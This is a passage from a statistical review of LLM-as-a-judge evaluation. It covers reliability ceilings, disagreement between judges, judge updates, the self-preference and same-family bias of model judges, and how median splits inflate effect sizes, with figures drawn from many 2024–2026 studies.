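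That interaction counts as error if researchers make a claim about how the models behave, because such a claim should hold for any competent judge. If they claim only that Claude Opus 4.5 scores one group higher than another, the interaction is part of the result.

### Why more items can't make up for a single judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out what follows from the formula for σ²_δ. Three of its four terms have n_i in the denominator, so they shrink towards zero as researchers add items. The term σ²_sj/n_j does not. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability therefore approaches

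σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

and cannot exceed it. More items give a more exact estimate of what this judge thinks of each model, but they don't show what another judge would think. This ceiling is also the correlation to expect between two judges' model averages if both judges scored unlimited items.

For questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.60, which means that σ²_sj is two-thirds as large as σ²_s. With k judges, only σ²_sj/k remains at unlimited items:

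- One judge: 1/(1 + 0.667) = 0.60
- Two judges: 1/(1 + 0.333) = 0.75
- Three judges: 1/(1 + 0.222) = 0.82

Three judges would thus exceed 0.80, a conventional threshold for good reliability. Yet Anand also reports that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 items. It needs so many because some models happen to do well on some questions, which is the model-by-item interaction. Anand estimates σ²_s at 0.044 and σ²_si at 0.286. With 30 items, σ²_si/n_i is 0.0095, and adding judges does not reduce it, so even unlimited judges would reach only 0.044/(0.044 + 0.0095) = 0.82. Because 0.80 is so close to this limit, reaching it takes many judges. On the same estimates, four judges and about 100 items would also reach 0.80. Anand's advice to add judges before items therefore applies only once a study has a reasonable number of items.

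Rerunning one judge doesn't count as adding judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes among repeated samples from the small judge Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the judge mostly repeated its own errors. Anand found that serving the same judge through a different provider produced at most 5% as much disagreement as there was between distinct models.

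### What 350,000 judgments showed

Anand's estimates come from about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) three times per item on a general scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set of items that Anand selected because models' scores on them differed widely. The number of systems was slightly different for the fourth set.

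Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge served by a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the panel a researcher would actually assemble.

| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 with 30 items, nine-judge estimate | Same, six-judge estimate |
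|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

Leaving out three judges raised MT-Bench's ceiling from poor to nearly adequate (0.798 before rounding). A ceiling therefore depends on both the items and the judges, and it means little unless the study names both. It also depends on which evaluated models are included. When Anand treated the 14 models as the things to be told apart, instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt, the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell to 0.40.

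The instructions mattered about as much as the panel. Anand rescored MT-Bench using the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. Because the prompt, scale and reference answers all changed together, it is unclear which of them helped.

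The same variances give a minimum detectable difference between two models, 1.96√(2σ²_δ). On MT-Bench with one judge and one run, it is 0.63 points with 30 items, 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80, and 0.47 even with unlimited items. A true difference of exactly this size would pass the threshold only half the time. Anand collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers and converted them to the 0–5 scale. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54.

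That comparison is somewhat harsh because the threshold, which comes from the nine-judge panel, is for two unrelated models. Many published improvements are differences between a model and a modified version of it, and a judge's reactions to two such similar models probably partly cancel out.

Human raters also disagree about how systems compare. On SummEval's human-rated summaries, the rater-by-system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers.

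### Does pairwise scoring remove the problem?

Anand also had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items in both orders. After dropping a few incomplete cases, Anand found a ceiling of 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Excluding the oldest models lowered it to between 0.95 and 0.97. Anand concludes that the low ceiling is specific to pointwise scoring and that one judge is enough for pairwise comparisons.

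The evidence that pairwise comparison raises the ceiling is weaker than it first appears. Anand writes that the lower ends of the pairwise intervals, 0.934 and 0.824, exceed every pointwise ceiling in the study, but this is true only of the nine-judge estimates. With the six current judges, the pointwise ceilings reached 0.92 and 0.93. The pairwise test also used fewer systems and judges, so some of the rise may come from the choice of models.

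Pairwise scoring also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first. The bias varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so it would not cancel out in a comparison. The 8.6-point difference was also larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published pairwise comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this bias.

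*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a larger experiment, found that differences between models depended strongly on the judge, even after balancing the order of the responses. It used 4,000 pairs of responses from nine models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Five judges assessed each pair in both orders. Han and Kim had predicted in advance that the median rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the judges' rankings of the models and the voters' would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

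| Judge | Kendall's τ with voters' ranking | Win rate of Anthropic's models, compared with voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | −10.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +10.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +7.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | +24.5 points |

More verdicts did not help the judges that disagreed with the voters. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the voters' choice in 22 of them, but Sonnet failed to in 6, Opus in 8 and Luna in 16. The voters' choices aren't necessarily correct, and Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its results. But the judges also disagreed with one another, whether or not the voters were right.

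### From single models to groups

A judge may score one model too high and another too low because of their phrasing. These errors mostly cancel in an average over ten models, so comparing groups is safer in this respect than comparing two models. But averaging doesn't remove a bias for or against something the whole group shares, such as long answers, a cautious tone or a common developer.

A judge's reaction to a model can be split into a part shared by the model's group and a part specific to the model. Averaging over n models in each group divides the variance of the specific part by n but does not reduce the shared part. The table shows the 95% margin of error that one judge would add to the difference between two groups, even with unlimited items. It uses Anand's nine-judge estimate for MT-Bench, where σ²_sj is about 0.029.

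| Models per group | All reactions peculiar to single models | Half of the variance shared within groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.47 | ±0.47 |
| 10 | ±0.15 | ±0.35 |
| No limit | 0 | ±0.34 |

Peculiar reactions make Cohen's d smaller, as random error does, because they spread out the averages within each group. A shared reaction changes the gap between the groups without changing that spread, so it can make d larger or smaller.

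Han and Kim's results include shared reactions. The last column of the table above averages the shifts for three Anthropic models, and it still ranges from −11.0 points with Flash-Lite to +24.5 with Luna. Replacing Flash-Lite with Luna would raise this group's win rate against the other models by 35.5 points. Some of these shifts involve judges scoring their own developer's models, which the next section covers, but Luna comes from OpenAI and its shift favoured Anthropic's models.

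The same risk applies to the gap Petrova and Burden found between closed and open-weight models. The judge's reactions to individual models should largely average out across their 24 models, but if it generally preferred the way closed models write, that preference would still affect the 0.65-point gap. The risk also applies to comparisons between two conditions. Section 9 describes a treatment effect that halved under a second judge.

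Adding judges helps only if they don't all react to the models in the same way. All five of Han and Kim's judges scored the models from Mistral and Alibaba 3 to 19 points lower than voters did, so swapping one of these judges for another would not reveal the gap between judges and voters. In generalizability theory, a reaction common to every judge counts toward σ²_s and so raises reliability.

Kishore simulated scores from three judges that all reward longer answers. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.93, and they agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Kishore detected the bias only by testing whether the difference between the judges' and humans' scores grew with answer length. Anand found a milder version of this problem in real data. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items on SummEval raised reliability from 0.71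 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Replacing or upgrading the judge

A simple check is to repeat the scoring with another judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that this changes the rankings more than rerunning the first judge does. Four judges at a temperature of 0 each ranked ten models on standard benchmarks ten times. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, always placed the same models in its top three, top five and so on, although models in the middle sometimes swapped places. But on Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from developers' product tiers and public rankings. Twelve held in every Gemini run, and eight held for every judge. Some answers on Arena-Hard had been cut off at a length limit, which affects the figures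 for that benchmark.

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 clear pairs, and both made the same mistake on the remaining one, so checking one against the other would have corrected nothing. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs but matched the voters on only 7 of them. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of the wrong conclusions, leaving 7 right out of 8, but gave no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Without the votes, a researcher could not have told whether the second judge shared the first judge's mistakes or helped remove them.

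Updating a judge can change more than how harshly it scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) chose their main analyses in advance, then had old and new versions of three judges score the same set of machine-learning research proposals.

| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Pairs tied under the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
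| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, within chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Rerunning an old version would also have replaced some of the top proposals, but the updates added 12 percentage points to that turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Gemma's average was the most misleading of the three because it barely changed despite the largest added turnover. Gemma's new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. If those thirds had come from a weak and a strong group of models, the update would have widened the gap between the groups by 1.2 standard deviations.

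Mistral 3.2 failed in another way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one and could list the defects of flawed proposals, so a researcher reading its explanations might not have noticed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in scores.

Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the new scores if only the average has moved. If the order has changed, they recommend rescoring everything with one version, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, they recommend not using the new judge. About 200 calls on proposals of known quality were enough to tell these cases apart. With the thresholds fixed beforehand, the same test showed that GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but still separated good proposals from bad ones.

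Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang made 18 comparisons across four datasets, between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and between successive releases of MiniMax. The only robust gains came from the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release differed detectably from the one before it.

A new judge may also respond differently to a prompt that researchers tuned for the old one. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, mostly for human-written texts. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered the average from Aya Expanse by 0.32.

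### When rankings survive a change of judge

In several benchmarks, differences between models depend far less on the judge. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how 11 models tutor students who refuse tasks, withdraw or become distressed. Three judges from different developers scored the same 4,323 responses, and the model rankings from each pair of judges correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.96 is consistent with about four swaps between models in adjacent ranks. The judges also agreed well on single responses, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.76.

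*Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses magistrate-level legal tasks, reports an average τ of 0.91 between four judges' rankings. *Pander Score* (2026) measures sycophancy. Adding Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from a third model family, did not reverse any statistically significant ordering of two models, although some differences lost significance.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Across these six judge configurations, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, differences between judges explained 0.2%, and the interaction between answer and judge explained 4.3%. Six configurations of two stronger models gave nearly the same scores.

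These percentages aren't directly comparable with Anand's, because Lin's analysis measures variance between answers and Anand's measures variance between models. A correct and an incorrect answer differ much more than two models' averages do, so answers will account for a large share of the variance under almost any competent judge. But Lin's averages also show little model-by-judge interaction. Sonnet's answers scored higher than Luna's by 1.2% of full marks when Luna was the judge and by 0.3% when Sonnet was, so changing the judge moved the difference by about 0.9% of full marks.

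Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria and levels, the intraclass correlation stayed at 0.88 to 0.89. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks, though judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original grades. The judges had agreed mainly because they could compare each response with the same official answer. This may also be why the ceiling on MT-Bench rose when Anand added the benchmark's reference answers.

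The contrast between these studies comes partly from how much their instructions left to the judge. Han and Kim asked only which response better served the user's request, so each judge had to decide what that meant. TutorCaseBench's judges checked yes-or-no criteria drawn from documented cases of what had helped a particular student. Sycophancy and deception scenarios have no official answers, but a rubric can still describe what a model must do to pass each one.

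The judge's effect on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models are. TutorCaseBench's models ranged from 31.7% to 55.8% success, so a judge would have to favour or penalise particular models strongly to reorder most of them. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected items and from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. When real differences are this small, the same disagreement between judges can change the order. On Arena-Hard, however, the share fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

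Weak judges account for some of the rest. They lowered Anand's ceilings, and in *CyclicJudge* (2026) only the weakest judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked a different model first on the benchmark MindEval. But stronger judges don't always do better, since Opus and Sonnet matched Chatbot Arena's voters less closely than the cheaper Haiku did.

A score can be stable across judges partly because the judge doesn't determine all of it. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, found that changing the judge altered the ranking of models by calibrated accuracy less than the ranking by recall on answerable questions. Calibrated accuracy also includes unanswerable questions, but a keyword check scored those, so changing the judge could not affect that part of the score.

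Judges can largely agree with voters on how models rank and still disagree on the size of a difference between groups. Haiku and Flash-Lite had the highest rank correlations with Chatbot Arena's voters, yet both gave Anthropic's three models a win rate 10 to 11 points lower than the voters did. Voters had already placed these models at the bottom of the nine, so marking them down further could hardly change the ranking, but it widened the gap between them and the rest. Some of this may reflect judges applying their preferences more consistently than individual voters do, but the size of the gap still depended on who was judging. Researchers who report a group difference should therefore recalculate the difference and its d under each judge.

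## Do judges favour models related to them?

In Han and Kim's Chatbot Arena experiment, Anthropic's three judges favoured Anthropic's models less, on average, than the two unrelated judges did. Anthropic's judges raised the models' win rate 2.3 points above the rate from human voters, and the unrelated judges raised it 6.8 points. Individual judges varied. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Anthropic's models a higher win rate than human voters did, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them a lower one, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave them the highest.

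A judge may score a related model highly for three reasons:

- Self-preference: it scores its own responses higher than equally good responses from other models.
- Family preference: it does the same for other models from its developer or model family.
- Quality: the related models really are better.

Self-preference and family preference are errors, so they contribute to b_A − b_B, the difference in error between the groups. Better quality contributes to the true difference, T_A − T_B.

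These errors matter most when the groups differ by developer, because averaging over more models doesn't remove favouritism towards a whole group. Most of the favouritism cancels if each group contains the same mix of developers, or if the same models appear under two conditions.

### Adjusting for quality

A judge may prefer its own responses because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from three model families and found that models that did well on a task were generally also accurate judges of it. Researchers therefore need to control for response quality when they measure favouritism.

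Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with a regression:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j (own response) + λ_F (same family) + η_d + error

S is the average human score for the response, and β_j is how strongly judge j's score depends on it. δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and η_d adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness. The term γ_j applies only when the judge scores its own response, and λ_F only when it scores another model from its family. For example, if β_j is 0.8, γ_j is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's response with an average human score of 0.5, but 0.65 to its own response with the same human score.

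Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged their own and one another's responses, and three trained people rated each response. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from their own model families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, similar to the gap between the average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates date from November 2024, and developers have since replaced the models.

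Some of that 0.02 may be a real difference in quality that the regression failed to remove. The human raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.54 for the mean of three raters. At that reliability, the regression removes only about half of any real difference in quality. If a judge's own responses were 0.04 better than the others, about 0.018 of that would be mistaken for self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy human scores can inflate their estimates, but they got similar results when judges from an uninvolved model family supplied the reference scores.

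### Does the judge prefer itself, or is the question too hard?

Other researchers measure self-preference on questions with known answers, by counting how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) objects that the judge answered all of these questions incorrectly. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct answer, and so may choose the wrong one whichever model wrote it.

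They proposed a baseline that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge then compares this substitute with the same correct answer. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the substitute)

The middle column below follows from the other two.

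| Judge and test | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses the substitute | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

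Across 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have reported. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answers.

The 89.6% figure is an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so it doesn't mean that every judge's self-preference nearly vanished. Much of what remained came from larger judges, but they failed few questions (20 for Qwen 2.5 72B on MATH-500). Large judges may also write more persuasive wrong answers than the models that supplied the substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability, and got consistent but less precise results.

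### Some judges mark themselves down

Questions about sycophancy or deception have no answer key, so researchers need another way to match responses on quality. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 open-ended requests. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated responses to the same request as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

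LongCat Flash Chat chose its own response in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, it judged pairs of equally good responses from other models and chose the one designated in advance 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it disfavoured its own responses by 22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly disfavoured them, and more capable judges were not reliably fairer.

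The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. Either of the two responses may be the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still seem to prefer itself. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may seem harsh on itself only because it writes in a style that it rates below others.

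If a judge favours its own work, removing that judge solves the problem. But if many judges like the style that one group of models uses, an unrelated judge may favour that group just as much.

### Comparing judges on the same family

Researchers can separate a judge's preference for its own model family from response quality and widely shared tastes by comparing how related and unrelated judges score the same models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) did this with four open-weight families. Judges from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own responses.

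To measure whether judges favour their own family, Awuni and colleagues compared the support a family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other judges. Support is the family's share of wins, with ties counting as half. The table also shows how much more each judge supported its own family than the other three, but on that measure a good judge from a strong family will seem biased even if it is fair.

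| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

After correcting for response quality, Qwen and Yi are equally biased towards related models, and the average bias across the four families is 6.7 points (95% CI 5.3 to 8.4). Adding human verdicts on 248 of the pairs as a further control for quality did not reduce the estimate. The uncorrected measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased because it mostly reflects how good their responses were (its correlation with estimated ability was 0.95).

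Familiarity may explain part of the preference. On average, each judge assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from its own family as to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Familiarity may not be the cause, though, since the same training could make text more predictable to a judge and also lead the judge to favour it.

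These judges were small by current standards and unstable. They changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed. Those pairs were counted as ties, which hides any preference in them. Among the remaining pairs the preference was 21.1 points, but the steadier judges account for a larger share of this subset, so Awuni and colleagues don't treat the figure as a corrected estimate.

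### Same-family leniency in a safety benchmark

More recent judges also show some preference for models from their own family when scoring harmful behaviour. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as requests for help with grooming or messages from a child who depends emotionally on the chatbot. Three judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and a response with a weighted average of at least 1.7 counted as unacceptable. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4.

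All three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the evaluated models. To check for favouritism, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 verdicts by single judges, with terms for the judge, the evaluated model, and whether the two belonged to the same family. Like Awuni's comparison, this separates family preference from a judge's severity and a model's average quality.

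The same-family coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge was related to the model. A response with a 50% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have a 41% chance under a related one. But the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was 1.834 on the same scale, about five times the size of the same-family coefficient. The five models in the regression stayed in the same order after the adjustment.

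The coefficient averages over three judges, but Opus carried 70% of the weight in the benchmark's scores and may have been more lenient towards its own family than the other judges were. The regression also omits Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate and comes from the same developer as Opus. Reassuringly, Claude Opus 4.6 still had one of the lower failure rates when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the panel.

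### Does a judge's character matter?

Developers now train their models' character, including their dispositions and values. A judge might therefore favour models with a similar character, whether or not they come from the same family. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) tested this by having models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

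Favouritism would alter the difference between the two groups only if it favoured one group's character, because a shift that is equal for both cancels out. Garg also found that sharing a model family didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. This fits the familiarity explanation better than the idea that judges recognise related models, because a judge can find a text predictable without identifying its author.

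### One related judge in three

Researchers often use a panel of judges to limit the influence of any one judge, but a single related judge can still bias the result. Suppose a study compares ten models from one developer (group A) with ten from other developers (group B) by having three judges compare pairs of responses, one from each group. The groups are equally good. The judges have equal weight. One comes from group A's developer, and the other two are unrelated to any of the models.

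Awuni's average of 6.7 points is slightly too large for this example, because each of their "other" judges was related to one of the competing families. By their equations, a family gains three-quarters of that figure, or 5.0 points, when its own judge scores it. The related judge therefore gives group A 55% of the wins, and the unrelated judges give it 50%. The panel's average is 51.7% for group A and 48.3% for group B, a false gap of 3.3 points.

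In general,

false gap = 2 × (related judge's share of the weight) × (its favouritism in points)

The table assumes that models' win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group.

| Related judge's share of the weight | Group A's win rate | False gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 51.7% | 3.3 points | 0.67 |
| 70%, as for Opus in *CAREBench* | 53.5% | 7.0 points | 1.4 |
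| All of it | 55.0% | 10.0 points | 2.0 |

So one related judge in three can produce a d between Cohen's medium and large even when the groups don't differ. To produce a d of 2, the judge would have to favour group A by 15 points, three times the estimate from Awuni's data. If only some of group A's models are related to the judge, the false gap shrinks in proportion. This would also have limited the effect of any favouritism in Petrova and Burden's study, where Claude was the only judge but the closed group included models from several developers.

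The simplest remedy is to recalculate the difference without the related judge. In pointwise scoring, researchers should remove that judge's scores for both groups, not only for its own developer's models. Otherwise different panels score the two groups, and differences in the judges' severity no longer cancel. For example, if the related judge is 0.6 points stricter than the other two, removing it for group A alone raises that group's average by 0.2 points relative to group B's. Another option is to add a judge related to group B, but this would balance the panel only if both judges favoured their related models equally. In Awuni's experiment, Gemma's preference for its own family was more than twice Llama's.

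## Can the choice of groups produce a large difference?

Even if a judge scores every model correctly, a comparison between groups can mislead, because researchers decide which models belong in which group. Suppose six models score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 for sycophancy. The scores are evenly spaced, so there is no sign of two kinds of model. If researchers call the top three "sycophantic" and the bottom three "candid", the groups average 3.8 and 3.2, the standard deviation within each is 0.2, and d is 3.0. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.02.

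### Comparing groups on the score that defined them

A median split divides cases into a high and a low group at the middle value of a score. Comparing the two halves on that same score guarantees a large d. For scores with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the calculation is:

- The upper half averages √(2/π) = 0.798 and the lower half −0.798, so the gap is 1.596.
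- The variance within each half is 1 − 2/π = 0.363, so the standard deviation is 0.603.
- d is 1.596/0.603 = 2.65.

If the scores are instead spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the halves average 0.25 and 0.75. Each half has a standard deviation of 0.5/√12 = 0.144, so d is 3.46.

Splitting scores at the median gives a d of about 3.46 for a uniform distribution and 2.65 for a normal one, although neither contains two classes. In a large sample, 3.46 is the most that a median split can produce from any symmetric distribution with a single peak, so a smaller value could come from a continuous range of models. Even if all the models behaved identically, a median split would still give a d of about 2.65 if the judge's random errors were normally distributed.

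Researchers can rule out pure noise by sorting the models on one set of prompts and comparing them on another. If the original differences were only noise, the expected d falls to zero. If each set of prompts gives scores with a reliability of 0.75, as in section 2's example with 300 responses per model, d falls only to about 1.5. Such a result shows that the models really differ, but not that they come in two types.

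Statisticians have studied the same problem in clustering, where an algorithm sorts cases into groups by similarity. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) points out that an algorithm can always find clusters, even when no real process separates the cases. In an example from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), an algorithm was set to find three clusters in data that contained two true groups. It split one of the true groups in half, and the halves had very different sample averages even though they came from the same population.

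Ordinary significance tests assume that researchers chose the groups before seeing the data. When the groups come from clustering the data, the tests produce far too many false positives, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. Defining the groups on one data set and testing them on another did not solve the problem, because researchers still have to assign each new case to a cluster, and the test is circular again if they use the case's measured values to do so. Newer tests, such as the one in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022), correct the p-value to account for how the groups were formed, but they don't make d a measure of the distance between natural types.

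### Comparing the groups on a second score

Studies more often split models on one score and compare them on another, for example splitting on capability and comparing sycophancy. A large d is then no longer guaranteed, but it depends on how the researchers make the split. If both scores are normally distributed and correlate at r,

d = 2rm / √(1 − r² + r²v)

Here m is how far the upper group's average splitting score lies above the overall mean, in standard deviations, and v is the variance of the splitting score within each group. If the groups are the top and bottom halves, m is 0.798 and v is 0.363. If they are the top and bottom quarters, with the middle half discarded, m is 1.271 and v is 0.242.

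| Correlation between the scores | d between halves | d between outer quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 3.68 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a study can therefore report a d of 0.87 from a median split or 1.41 from the outer quarters. The formula in section 2 converts these values to correlations of 0.40 and 0.58, so the median split understates the relationship and the outer quarters overstate it. The slope is 0.5 in both cases, so a difference of one standard deviation on the first score goes with a difference of half a standard deviation on the second. Section 10 applies these figures to a study of models' sophistication and disinhibition.

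Psychologists have compared extreme groups since at least 1900, when Alfred Binet tested the five children he considered most intelligent and the six he considered least intelligent in a class of 32. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) review the practice in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* and confirm by simulation that it can greatly enlarge standardised effects. They repeat the statistician Leonard Feldt's 1961 warning that extreme groups can show whether a linear relationship exists but not how strong it is.

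Using extreme groups is legitimate when the second measurement is expensive and researchers take it only for cases at the extremes of the first. Feldt calculated that a t-test has the most power when each group contains about 25% to 27% of the cases. For instance, a team could use automatic scores to choose 20 models from a pool of 80, and pay experts to read transcripts from only those 20. But as Preacher and colleagues note, the gain in power disappears if researchers have already measured every case and then discard the middle. This is the usual situation with language models, because a judge can score them all.

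The main objection to median splits is instead that they discard information about individual differences (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002). A model just above the median counts the same as the highest scorer, but differently from a nearly identical model just below the median. *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* adds that median splits reduce statistical power and effect sizes and make studies harder to compare. They are still common. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* reports about 1,350 search results since 2020 that mention both "median split" and "obesity".

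Some researchers defend median splits. A 2025 study of mood disorders, *Exploring the alignment between clinician-reported assessment of social autonomy and patient-reported assessment*, used them for exploration because they make groups easy to see and describe. It cites Iacobucci and colleagues, who consider median splits reliable in suitable designs. The cancer-research guideline *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* says that splitting at the median, or at another percentile chosen in advance, does not introduce bias, but choosing the cutpoint that gives the smallest p-value does.

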